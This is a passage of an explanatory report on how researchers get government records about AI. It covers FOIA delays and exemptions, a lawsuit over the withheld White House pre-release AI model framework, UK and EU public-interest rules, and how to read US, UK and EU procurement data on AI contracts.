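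Appealing within the Commerce Department rarely helps. Its lawyers closed 21 appeals in 2024, after a median of 388 working days. They overturned one decision in part and none completely. A requester who can afford a lawsuit would do better to file one once the legal deadline passes.

### The White House, the UK and the EU

The U.S. Department of Justice's summary for 2025 gives no separate figures for White House offices such as the Office of Science and Technology Policy, but anyone can download each agency's data from FOIA.gov.

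UK public bodies have 20 working days to answer, like US agencies. DSIT took exactly 20 to answer the successful request for Kyle's chats. The UK's published success rates aren't directly comparable with the American ones, because the Cabinet Office counts only "resolvable" requests, excluding those for information the department doesn't hold. Central government has released everything in response to well under half of resolvable requests in recent years. The most comparable American figure is the 18.9% in the first row of the table of success rates.

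The EU's institutions have 15 working days to answer a request and can take 15 more in exceptional cases. A contested request can take far longer. The dispute over letters from technology companies to Commissioner Virkkunen lasted a year.

### Do AI-written requests add to the load?

A chatbot can draft a plausible request in seconds, and a simple program can send it to a hundred agencies. *AI and FOIA*, published by the free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, warns that such requests could overwhelm agencies just as the government is cutting the staff who answer them.

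In the FOIA Advisory Committee's survey, 46% of respondents said they had received AI-generated requests, 4% said they hadn't and 50% didn't know. Among those who had, 58% thought AI wrote no more than a tenth of their requests, and 6% thought it wrote more than half.

Respondents were mostly guessing which requests were written with AI. They pointed to near-identical wording, slightly wrong legal citations, and batches of 50 to 100 requests arriving within minutes. Only one mentioned running a request through detection software, and one said the requester had admitted using AI. The committee points out that people have for years used letter generators and automated scripts to send requests. A well-written AI request would also pass unnoticed, so the true share could be higher or lower.

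The request totals are also inconclusive. Requests have risen by 84% since 2022, just before chatbots became popular, but Homeland Security accounts for more than half of the increase in 2025. Requests to the Commerce Department fell from 1,228 in the first three months of 2025 to about 720 between April and June 2026. These are different times of year, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't suggest a flood of requests.

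Bulk submissions probably burden some offices, but they are unlikely to be the main reason AI researchers wait so long for records from NIST, because NIST's backlog grew while it received fewer requests.

### Does AI processing reduce it?

In early 2025, 18.6% of agencies told OGIS that they used AI or machine learning to answer requests. The best argument for doing so is the volume of records. Large agencies now archive tens to hundreds of millions of emails, according to the University of Maryland College of Information's *The Case For Applying AI to FOIA Processing*, and keyword searches work poorly on collections that size. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that AI can find relevant messages that lack the expected words and make a first pass at redaction.

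Homeland Security uses AI to process FOIA requests more than most agencies do, and it plans to expand that use. Its pending requests still rose from 221,068 to 245,572 during fiscal year 2025, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing*. The increase doesn't prove the tools failed, since the department also closed about 100,000 more requests than in 2024 with 30% fewer staff. AI may have contributed to that, but so may an easier mix of requests or staff closing more cases without releasing anything. Nobody can tell from the published totals how much each factor contributed.

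The health department is testing AI to process its Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests, Robles (2026) reported on 30 November in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches 'radical transparency' website*. In *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents*, Dent (2026) raised the possibility that AI redaction will lead agencies to withhold more.

Adam Marshall, a lawyer who has litigated requests for journalists for more than a decade, wants agencies to test these tools first. He made the proposal in *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published on 30 September 2026. He acknowledges that the present system is slow, noting that the Education Department took 171 days on average to answer a simple request in 2025 and that many reporters have given up on FOIA for anything with a shorter deadline than a book.

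Marshall's first step is to judge the risk of each use by how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. He considers the risk low for acknowledging requests, telling people where they are in the queue, and sorting or removing duplicate documents, and high for the decisions at the core of FOIA. His second step is to measure whether a tool helps agencies disclose as much non-exempt information as possible, as quickly as possible. An agency could check, for example, whether a new search tool shortens its response times.

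The government has done little of this. In 2024 a subcommittee that included Marshall asked the Justice Department for guidance on AI in FOIA work, and the department has not issued any. The White House budget office's 2025 memo on AI requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" uses but doesn't list FOIA processing as one, though Marshall thinks it should.

His demand for testing is reasonable, and some people who favour AI in FOIA offices share it. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Further Thoughts on FOIA's Future*, for instance, suggests uses for generative AI but questions claims about its performance in legal document searches that aren't backed by rigorous comparisons. Speed alone would be a poor measure, because a tool that blacked out too much or missed half the relevant emails would also close requests faster. A fair trial would give the same request to staff with and without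 the tool, then compare the records they found, the passages they withheld and the time until the requester received something. Given NIST's figures, time until closure would be the wrong measure.

Software also can't fix every cause of delay. Michele Kimball argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Tackling the Root Causes of Delays for Government Information* that the government's internal infrastructure can't handle the requests it gets. Some offices barely function, and one respondent to the committee's survey reported that their agency had received no requests since it laid off its intake team in February 2025.

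### Delays against the pace of model releases

The government announced NIST's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. If someone had requested the agreements and related emails that day, and the request had taken the median 273.5 working days for a complex request that produces records, the papers would have arrived in early October 2025.

By then OpenAI had released a preview of its reasoning model o1 (September 2024), GPT-4.5 (February 2025), o3 (April) and GPT-5 (August). Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), Claude 4 (May) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September). The papers came more than a year too late to be used in a debate about whether o1 was safe to release.

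A narrow request would be faster but would still lag behind model releases. If somebody had asked for a single document about GPT-4.5 on the day of its release, 27 February 2025, and waited the median time for a simple request that produced records, they would have received it in late May, six weeks after OpenAI released o3.

Some records stay useful for longer. The terms of a testing agreement also apply to later models, and the dates of government tests would still be useful years later. A researcher could collect those dates by filing a small request at every major launch. If NIST treated each request as simple, the dates would arrive about three months after each launch, but the agency might instead merge the requests into a larger, slower one, as it did with 33 other requests in 2024.

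## Which legal exemptions keep AI records closed?

Staff can find the right records, find them on time and still withhold every page. FOIA has nine exemptions, and four of them matter most for records about AI companies. The Justice Department's figures for fiscal year 2025 show how seldom agencies use those four:

| Exemption | What it protects | Share of all exemption uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classified information | 0.21% |
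| 3 | Information that another statute bars agencies from releasing | 7.11% |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information | 0.68% |
| 5 | Internal deliberation and legal advice | 6.03% |

Most of the other 86% were for personal privacy and law enforcement, exemptions that staff apply to immigration and police files. The shares reflect what most people ask for, so they are a poor guide to how an agency would handle a request for its correspondence with OpenAI.

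### What an agency has to show

Exemption 1 covers information that an executive order allows to be kept secret for the sake of national defence or foreign policy, and that an official has properly classified under that order. The main classification order dates from 2009, and the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, applied it in a privacy group's lawsuit. Before classifying information, an official must judge that disclosing it could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage.

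The 2009 order forbids officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. They may classify a document after someone requests it, but only if a senior official directs the decision and considers each document separately. Judges can review these decisions, though they usually give substantial weight to an agency's sworn explanation. If the existence of a record is secret, the agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has one, which lawyers call a Glomar response.

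Exemption 3 lets agencies withhold information that another statute protects from disclosure. That statute must either leave officials no choice about withholding or set particular criteria for it. Any such statute passed since late October 2009 must also specifically cite Exemption 3. Once a judge accepts that the statute covers the information, the agency does not have to show that release would cause harm.

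At least two of these statutes bear on AI. The export-control law generally bars the Commerce Department from releasing information about licence applications, which would include a chip maker's application to sell AI chips abroad. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to tell the government about hacking threats. In return, it bars agencies from releasing the "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share. (Some laws that require developers to send safety reports to regulators contain secrecy clauses too.)

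The test for Exemption 4 changed in 2019. Until then, an agency usually had to show that release would probably cause substantial harm to a company's competitive position. The case that changed the test began when the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop took in food stamps every year. The department released the shops' names and addresses but not the amounts, and a grocers' trade group took the case to the Supreme Court to defend the refusal.

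In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Court ruled 6–3 for the grocers and dropped the competitive-harm test. The Court held that business information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is required. Justice Breyer, writing for the three justices in the minority, would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

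A frontier developer should pass this test easily. Developers routinely keep their training methods and unpublished test results private, and a testing agreement can provide the assurance. Agencies must also normally tell a company before they release its information, so that the company can object and, if necessary, sue to block the release.

Exemption 5 covers documents within or between agencies that the government could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. It takes in several legal privileges:

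- The deliberative process privilege protects advice and drafts that officials wrote before a decision. It doesn't protect the decision itself, and the Supreme Court held in 1975 that agencies must release the rules they actually apply.
- Attorney-client privilege protects confidential legal advice.
- The presidential communications privilege protects documents that the President or his close advisers wrote or received while making presidential decisions. It can cover final documents as well as drafts.

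In 2016 Congress added a further condition, the "foreseeable harm" rule. An agency may withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if the law prohibits release. The D.C. Circuit has since rejected generic claims that release would make officials less candid. In a 2021 case over FBI records, it required a "focused and concrete" explanation of how releasing that type of document would impede deliberation.

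The federal appeals court in New York held in 2022 that, to withhold records under Exemption 4, an agency must foresee harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. This restores part of the harm requirement that *Argus Leader* removed. Agencies can reply that the Trade Secrets Act already prohibits release, because it makes it a crime for officials to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. The Supreme Court has not ruled on that argument. The foreseeable harm rule helps requesters least with Exemption 3, which by definition involves a legal prohibition.

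### An unpublished framework for new models

One pending lawsuit over AI policy involves all four exemptions. It stems from *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The order's third section created two arrangements, and the difference between them matters for the lawsuit. One is a "classified benchmarking process", which the order instructs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to run, as quoted in Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026). Its tests measure how well an AI model can carry out or assist cyberattacks, and officials use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

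The other arrangement is a "voluntary framework" under which a developer gives the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a covered model, and selected "trusted partners" then get it before the general public. The order does not designate this framework as classified, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). Protect Democracy, the plaintiff in the lawsuit, is a US non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government.

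According to an analysis on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, officials had earlier considered a 90-day review, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Joining may be close to mandatory in practice, according to the same analysis, because a company that stays out risks national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive. Anthropic suspended access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. The bureau relied on an export-control power that nobody had used before to control access to a model, as Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) describes. Trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 first, and the bureau lifted all the controls on 30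 June. The government has not published the partners' names or its criteria for choosing them.

Part of this account comes from a public court docket. Legion LegalTech sued the government on 23 June, and Protect Democracy cites the company's complaint for the 90-minute deadline. The government would probably withhold the directive itself under Exemption 3, because the export-control law also shields information about enforcement. In late June OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit its own forthcoming models to government-vetted partners.

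On 14 July the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which agencies and AI companies coordinate on finding and fixing software flaws. It named no participating company, published no terms and identified no legal authority.

The White House finished its framework for evaluating AI models around 1 August. An unnamed official told the news site Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone". On 4 August officials went through the document with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, as Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

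Some of the framework's contents leaked to Axios, whose sources said that it covers closed-source systems with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security and excludes open-source models. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with logged access, and the company's employees would face restrictions on using it. By 4 August, reporters had published more of the framework's contents than the FOIA request has produced since.

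The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), sent by a group of senators in August, asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its policy within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, urged the President to publish the White House's framework for testing AI models, but accepted that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. CBS News reported that month that the framework was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

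Budd wrote in June in response to reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the testing body at NIST, had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If those reports were right, outsiders would have to request findings that they could previously read online.

### From request to refusal in twelve weeks

On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent near-identical requests to the Treasury, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cyber policy from the White House. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) lists six categories of records. For both the framework and GOLD EAGLE, the group sought the text or terms, the participating companies, and the legal authority. It also asked for expedited processing and an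 index of any withheld records.

Only ONCD replied substantively within the ten-day limit to the request for expedited processing, writing that it would need "more than 20 days due to limited resources". The science office asked Protect Democracy to deliver the request by another route, and the Treasury and the export bureau sent nothing.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Three of the four bodies still had three days left before their ordinary deadline, but FOIA lets a requester sue over expedited processing alone. The group asked the judge to order the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and to hand over the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September.

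Protect Democracy gave three reasons for urgency. GOLD EAGLE depended on legal protections in the 2015 cybersecurity Act, which were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed them. New models were going through the secret review every few weeks. State legislators, investors and independent evaluators had to make decisions without seeing the federal rules. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists a sworn statement from California state senator Josh Becker among its supporting papers.

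The two sides then reached an agreement, and in a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, records given to AI companies that disclose GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records identifying the legal authority for both programmes. It no longer asked for lists of the AI companies taking part.

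On 30 October the government withheld all the records. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the refusal came "despite" the September agreement. Bot Mutiny, a small news site about AI, goes through the government's letter and Vaughn index item by item in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The agencies found 30 records totalling 60 pages and claimed that they could not reasonably separate out any part for release.

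Twelve weeks is fast compared with NIST's median of about 13 months for complex requests that produced records. Protect Democracy got a quick search and an index by naming a document, narrowing its request and suing early, but those steps couldn't overcome the exemptions.

### What the index gave away

A judge has to be able to assess each claim from the Vaughn index, so the index gives the requester some information as well:

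| Record | Pages | Date (2026) | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3, 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, including discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs, identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3, 4 |

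The government cited Exemption 1 for 29 of the 30 records. Across all federal agencies, that exemption accounts for about one in 500 exemption uses. The first figure is a share of records and the second a share of exemption uses, but the gap shows that national shares predict little about a request like this one.

The descriptions show that the framework is only seven pages long, which leaves little room for detailed testing standards. By 25 June, more than a month before the date on the framework, officials were already telling labs which partners they had cleared, so approvals began before the written rules were finished. Officials were still sending these messages in mid-September, after the lawsuit began, and averaged more than two a week.

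The government's justification for withholding the 28 messages also suggests how the process works. The government described the trusted partners as "derived from" confidential customer lists that had gone to ONCD for national security purposes. Apparently, a developer sends ONCD a list of its customers, officials clear some or all of them, and someone in government then sends the developer the approved names. Before the index appeared, Protect Democracy knew only that trusted partners existed. The index doesn't show how many customers officials rejected or why.

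The government offered one record on legal authority, the draft order of 24 May. The President signed the final order nine days later, and the framework and GOLD EAGLE followed. Either the four bodies have no later document that identifies the legal basis for these programmes, their search missed it, or they read the request narrowly. Protect Democracy can press them on which is true, because a requester may challenge the adequacy of a search as well as the exemptions.

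The index lists no record described as terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE. Perhaps nobody has written any down, or they may be in the files of the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security. Both helped launch the clearinghouse, but Protect Democracy did not send its request to either.

If the government had given a Glomar response, refusing to confirm or deny that the framework existed, outsiders would have learned none of this. That refusal would have been hard to defend, because the President had already announced the framework and officials had discussed it with reporters.

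### Whether the claims would survive in court

The main dispute is over the framework itself. In the October letter, the government argued that unauthorised disclosure of the framework "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". Protect Democracy argued in its September filings that the President's order classified only the benchmarking. The group pointed to the official's remark to Axios and noted that companies had seen the document. It also stressed that it was not asking for the classified tests or the thresholds.

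Protect Democracy's reading of the order seems right, but it does not settle whether the text is classified. Officials can classify a document under the general 2009 rules whether or not another presidential order mentions classification. An anonymous remark to a reporter does not normally bind the government, because courts look for an official disclosure. Sharing the text with companies does not mean it is unclassified either, since company employees with clearances may read classified papers.

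If the official was right on 3 August, somebody classified the framework later. If that happened after the request arrived on 7 August, the stricter procedure for requested documents would apply. The government's phrase "grave damage" also doesn't match the 2009 order, which defines Secret information by "serious damage" and Top Secret information by "exceptionally grave damage". This may only be loose drafting, but a judge could fairly ask which level officials chose, and when.

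The 28 messages were mostly emails to AI labs, and officials are allowed to send classified information only to cleared people over approved systems. Unless the emails met those conditions, officials either mishandled the information or classified it afterwards.

Exemption 3 seems to fit the framework poorly. The 2015 Act protects cyber threat indicators and defensive measures that others share with the government. On a plain reading, a document that officials wrote about their own review process is neither. The customer lists came from companies, but a list of customers does not obviously describe a threat or a defensive measure. The government may have a fuller argument that it has yet to make in court. A lapse of the Act would not help Protect Democracy on this point, because information shared while the Act was in force would stay protected.

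How Exemption 5 applies depends largely on whether the seven pages are a draft. White House officials told Axios that the framework was final, but Forlini reported that companies were reviewing "the current draft" a few days after the date on the document. The deliberative process privilege would protect a draft but not final rules that officials are applying. If that privilege fails, the government could claim the presidential communications privilege. Court records in *Council on American-Islamic Relations* show that Homeland Security used it to withhold in full a report, required by a 2017 order, on screening travellers.

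That privilege has limits too. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of a presidential directive on foreign aid, which the White House had distributed widely within the government and had never classified. The AI framework went outside the government, to OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. If a judge rejected the classification claim, that difference would help Protect Democracy a good deal.

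The government's case for withholding the other records looks stronger. A draft order with lawyers' comments is close to the core of what Exemption 5 protects. Another document may name the statute the government relies on, but if none exists, officials need not create one to answer the request.

Customer lists are also plainly commercial, and most companies guard them, so *Argus Leader* favours the government. The best counter-argument is that Exemption 4 covers information "obtained from a person" outside the government, while the messages record officials' own decisions about which customers to approve. A judge might accept this and still let the names stay secret, because releasing the approvals would reveal the customers. Staff could perhaps release the number of customers approved without naming any.

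Partial release is probably the most realistic outcome for the framework too. The President's order already discloses the scheme's 30-day access period, trusted partners and voluntary basis, so at least some sentences in the framework's seven pages probably repeat public facts, which staff could separate out. The document is short enough for the judge to read in private and check.

Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November 2026, and there appears to have been no news of one by early December. Protect Democracy wrote its main arguments before the government claimed any exemption, so it has yet to answer the claims under Exemptions 3, 4 and 5.

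### How the UK and the EU weigh the public interest

Much of Protect Democracy's September case concerned the public interest: investors, legislators and safety researchers needed to know the rules. These arguments can win a faster answer or a fee waiver. They count for little against Exemptions 1, 3, 4 and 5, because FOIA doesn't tell judges to weigh the harm from releasing such records against the benefit. UK and EU law do require that comparison, for some grounds of refusal:

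| What the public body wants to protect | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Exemption 1: not weighed | Section 24: weighed. Section 23, on the security services: not weighed | Public security: not weighed |
| Secrecy under another law | Exemption 3: not weighed | Section 44: not weighed | No general equivalent |
| Business information | Exemption 4: not weighed | Section 43, commercial interests: weighed. Section 41, confidences: not weighed under the Act | Commercial interests: weighed |
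| Internal discussion and legal advice | Exemption 5: not weighed | Sections 35, 36 and 42: weighed in nearly all cases | Weighed |

In the UK, a public body relying on a "qualified" exemption must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in disclosure, so a tie favours release. The body makes the first judgement, but the ICO and then a tribunal can replace it with their own.

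National security is a qualified ground for secrecy, so a department withholding a British version of the AI framework would have to explain why secrecy mattered more than public scrutiny. It would not have to do so for anything that came from the security services or related to them. That exception could cover a lot of AI testing, because the AI Security Institute's work on hacking overlaps with that of the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Any paper the Centre supplied would be exempt however strong the public interest.

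Section 41 protects information that a public body obtained from someone else in confidence, such as a developer's unpublished safety report. The exemption is absolute, but officials still have to consider the public interest, because it can be a defence to a claim for breach of confidence. In 2006 the tribunal held that Derry City Council had not "obtained" its airport agreement with Ryanair from the airline, because the two sides had negotiated it. By the same reasoning, section 41 would not normally protect a testing agreement between the AI Security Institute and a developer, and the department would have to rely on section 43 and weigh the public interest.

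The EU's regulation on access to documents is closer to the US approach on security. If the Commission shows that release would undermine public security, defence or international relations, it must refuse, and the EU courts mostly check its decision for clear errors. The exceptions for commercial interests, legal advice, and inspections and investigations give way to an "overriding public interest in disclosure". The Commission can withhold internal papers only if release would "seriously" undermine decision-making, so their protection is somewhat weaker.

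An overriding public interest in disclosure is hard to prove because the EU courts expect the requester to point to specific circumstances, and a general appeal to transparency usually fails. The courts also let the Commission presume that releasing certain classes of documents, such as the files of open competition cases, would do harm. If they extended that presumption to the AI Office's investigations of developers, the Commission could refuse requests for an entire file without examining each document.

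Requesters have had more success obtaining records of legal advice. In *Sweden and Turco v Council* (2008), the EU's highest court held that openness about legal advice on draft legislation can be an overriding public interest, because it lets citizens see the arguments behind a law. Protect Democracy has no comparable rule to use against the draft order of 24 May. But the EU ruling concerned legislation, so it might not help someone requesting legal advice about a voluntary scheme that no parliament had voted on.

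## What can contract records show about governments and AI companies?

Procurement records often show which agency bought what from which company. Governments publish them without waiting for a request, usually within days or weeks, and anyone can search them for free. The sums need careful reading, though, and the databases rarely include the terms of the deal. Other government records can be much harder to get. Protect Democracy had to sue to get a list of 30 documents, and the government withheld all of the documents themselves.

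### What each database holds

US agencies advertise planned purchases on SAM.gov, a site run by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying agency. Attachments to these notices can be the most informative procurement records, because they describe what officials want a system to do and how they will judge bids. After signing a contract, officials report it to a federal procurement data system. USAspending, a Treasury site, republishes the entry alongside data from agencies' financial accounts.

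Agencies must report every transaction of $25,000 or more, according to *About the Data* (2025), the guide to USAspending. Contracts normally appear on the site within five days of signing, but the Defense Department's appear after 90 days. These are the fields that matter most to someone looking for AI companies:

| USAspending field | What it means | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The company that signed the contract | It may be a reseller and not the AI developer |
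| Awarding agency and funding agency | The agency that signed, and the one whose budget pays | They can differ |
| Award amount, or obligations | Money the government has legally committed so far | It changes as officials amend the contract |
| Potential award amount | The ceiling if officials use every option | Officials may never spend it |
| Outlays | Money the government has paid | It is missing if the agency's accounts and contract data don't share an award number |
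| Product or service code | The type of purchase | AI usually falls under broad headings such as software or research |
| Description | A short summary of the purchase | It may contain only an internal code |

The UK's equivalent is Find a Tender, where public bodies have had to post a series of notices, from the first advertisement to the award and later changes, since the Procurement Act 2023 took effect in February 2025. The value in a notice is the most the buyer expects to pay, so it is closer to a ceiling than a commitment. Government departments also publish lists of their payments above £25,000, and researchers can add up a company's entries to estimate what a department has paid it.

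Tenders Electronic Daily (TED) is the EU's database of notices from public buyers in all member states. EU law requires a notice for most purchases above a threshold, which is about €140,000 for central governments. An award notice normally gives the buyer, the winner, the value and the number of bids. If the buyer skipped open competition, the notice also gives the reason. TED doesn't track payments, and buyers may leave out the value or the winner if publishing it would harm commercial interests.

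### A $200 million agreement with $2 million committed

On 16 June 2025 the Defense Department announced an agreement with OpenAI to build prototypes of frontier AI for military and office work. News reports called it a $200 million contract. The department's announcement gave two figures:

| Amount | OpenAI agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | $200,000,000 | Department's announcement |
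| Committed at signing | $1,999,998 | Department's announcement |
| Paid | Unknown | The announcement gave no payments |

The government committed 1% of the headline figure when it signed. It could commit more later by amending the agreement, so a researcher would have to follow those amendments to learn how much OpenAI was due.

The word "award" can also cause confusion because it refers to different amounts. When a company announces an "award", it usually quotes the ceiling. Federal Spending Transparency, the government's project on spending data, defines the award amount on USAspending as the total that the government has obligated. An outlay is a payment that settles an obligation, according to the official data definition *Gross Outlay Amount By Award CPE*. Commercial services that resell the data also distinguish ceilings from obligations, as GovTribe's *Federal award values and transactions*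 does.

Anthropic signed a similar agreement with the same Pentagon office in July 2025, for two years and up to $200 million. Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, received agreements with the same ceiling that month. The four ceilings, including OpenAI's, total $800 million. That is the most the Pentagon could have spent under the agreements, and it may have spent far less.

The choice of column can change the apparent size of the whole market. For *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Spending by the U.S. Government* (2024), Larson, Denford and colleagues at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, searched for federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" in the description. They reported that the potential value of these contracts grew nearly thirteenfold in the year to August 2023, from $355 million to $4.56 billion, while obligations grew about two and a half times, from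 $261 million to $675 million.

The total value of government AI contracts depends on what counts as an AI contract. *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2023) puts federal contracts with companies whose services rely on AI at over $2 billion in fiscal year 2022 alone. This definition includes many contracts that a search for "artificial intelligence" would miss. Both approaches can be valid, but comparing a total from one with a total from the other would not give a reliable measure of growth.

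### Purchases that leave little trace

A search for "Anthropic" or "OpenAI" in the recipient field finds only the contracts that those companies signed themselves. Agencies buy a lot of software through resellers, and the field then lists the reseller. An agency that already pays Amazon, Google or Microsoft for cloud computing can often use an AI model through the same account, and that spending is hidden in the cloud bill.

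A government's contract with an AI company may not show when the government began using the company's model, because agencies can get access through other companies. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a version for national security customers through other companies' platforms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's own agreement with the Pentagon came only in July 2025, so dating the relationship from that agreement would put its start at least half a year too late.

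Subcontract reports should fill part of this gap, because a main contractor must report any subcontract worth $30,000 or more. *About the Data* lists several problems with these reports. Contractors often reported the same subcontract repeatedly, sometimes so many times that the reported total exceeded the main contract's value. A system change in March 2025 should prevent new duplicates. Other reports arrive late or have missing fields, and agencies differ widely in how closely they check them.

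The Pentagon's main agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to trace than its ordinary purchases because they were "other transactions", a type of deal that Congress created so that agencies could work with companies unwilling to accept ordinary procurement rules. The law doesn't clearly require agencies to report these deals to USAspending, and in 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, suggested that Congress should require it. Another statute lets the Defense Department withhold for five years the proposals and business plans that companies submit in confidence for such deals.

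Contract records can also miss very cheap deals. In August 2025 GSA announced that agencies could have Claude or ChatGPT for $1, and in September it offered xAI's Grok for 42 cents. Agencies generally need not report purchases below about $10,000, so a department could give all its staff a chatbot without creating a contract entry.

Even if the price is public, the reasoning behind the purchase may not be. In July 2026 Public Citizen asked the White House budget office for its final reviews of Grok, including any on privacy, security and civil rights. The group wrote in its letter, *FOIA Request Seeks OMB Records on Grok AI’s Use* (2026), that as far as it knew, the office had released none of them. Reporters had covered the GSA deal ten months earlier, so the public knew that agencies could buy Grok and how little it cost, but not whether anyone had checked that it was suitable.

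*About the Data* lists the Federal Reserve, the Postal Service, Congress, most of the courts and the Federal Housing Finance Agency among the public bodies that don't report to USAspending. When the housing agency's director announced on social media in February 2026 that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products, a researcher relying on USAspending could not have known that the agency used them.

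Public contract data omits classified contracts if the entry itself would reveal a secret. This gap matters more as frontier models move onto classified networks. The data also omits agreements that involve no purchase, such as those to test a model before release. The UK signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 and these were published, but they were statements of intent with no contract price, so they do not belong on Find a Tender.

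USAspending publishes data about contracts, not the contracts themselves. Someone who wants the text usually has to file a FOIA request, and the agency may withhold some or all of it under Exemption 4. The UK requires most public bodies to publish a copy of any contract worth more than £5 million, but they may redact it. In 2023, NHS England hired Palantir, a data-analysis company, to build a platform for patient and hospital data. NHS England published a 586-page contract with 417 pages blacked out, according to the campaign group Good Law Project.

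### What two years of state requests found

US states run their own contract databases, and they buy many of the AI systems that affect people's benefits, schooling or bail. The best-known attempt to survey these purchases is *Outsourced & Automated* (Fergusson, 2023), a report from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). It draws on contracts from state databases, records that EPIC requested, and interviews with procurement experts, officials and legal aid groups.

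*Here Comes the Sun(shine Week)* (Zhou, 2024) recounts how EPIC sent requests to 27 states and the District of Columbia, gathered more than 9,000 records over two years, and identified 621 contracts. Deloitte, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, better known for consulting and information services, were among the main suppliers. At least nine states, including California and New York, used a Deloitte system that screens unemployment benefit claims and can in some cases reject one without human review. In 2021, an employee of a Deloitte subcontractor got into Ohio's version and removed fraud flags in exchange for money. She could still open applications after losing her job.

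These records show who supplies a system and what it decides about people, which is more than a USAspending entry usually shows. They are weaker evidence of how well the systems work. For instance, Pondera, a Thomson Reuters company, claimed in a sales proposal to the District of Columbia that its fraud software would be a "force multiplier" for investigators. Fergusson also reports that Thomson Reuters' Fraud Detect was "available to" 42 states, though not all of them necessarily used it.

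The total of 621 also depends on a broad definition. The study counted anything that automates a process or helps officials make a decision, including simple rules that work like a flowchart. This makes sense for a study of benefits, since a crude rule can cut off someone's income as surely as a neural network can, but it means the figure isn't a count of machine-learning systems, let alone frontier developers' products. The study came out in September 2023, before most governments had bought generative AI.

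EPIC's staff found state websites with incomplete entries, poor search tools, and technology contracts scattered across unrelated categories. Some sites had the documents for one contract but not for a similar one. A missing record is therefore weak evidence that a state did not buy something, and EPIC's count of 621 is better read as a minimum under its definition.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, later identified more than 1,000 AI contracts in California, Utah and Florida alone. That total is higher than EPIC's 621 probably because of both real growth and a different way of counting, but the totals don't show how much each contributed. The federation also found that agencies might not ask about bias testing, access to training data or how a model reaches its decisions. When they don't, even the full text of a contract would not cover those points. In September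 2026, EPIC published *Protecting Privacy Through Stronger Procurement Policy* (Forbes, 2026), which proposed ways for Maine to write privacy safeguards into its technology purchases.

### Inventories of AI systems

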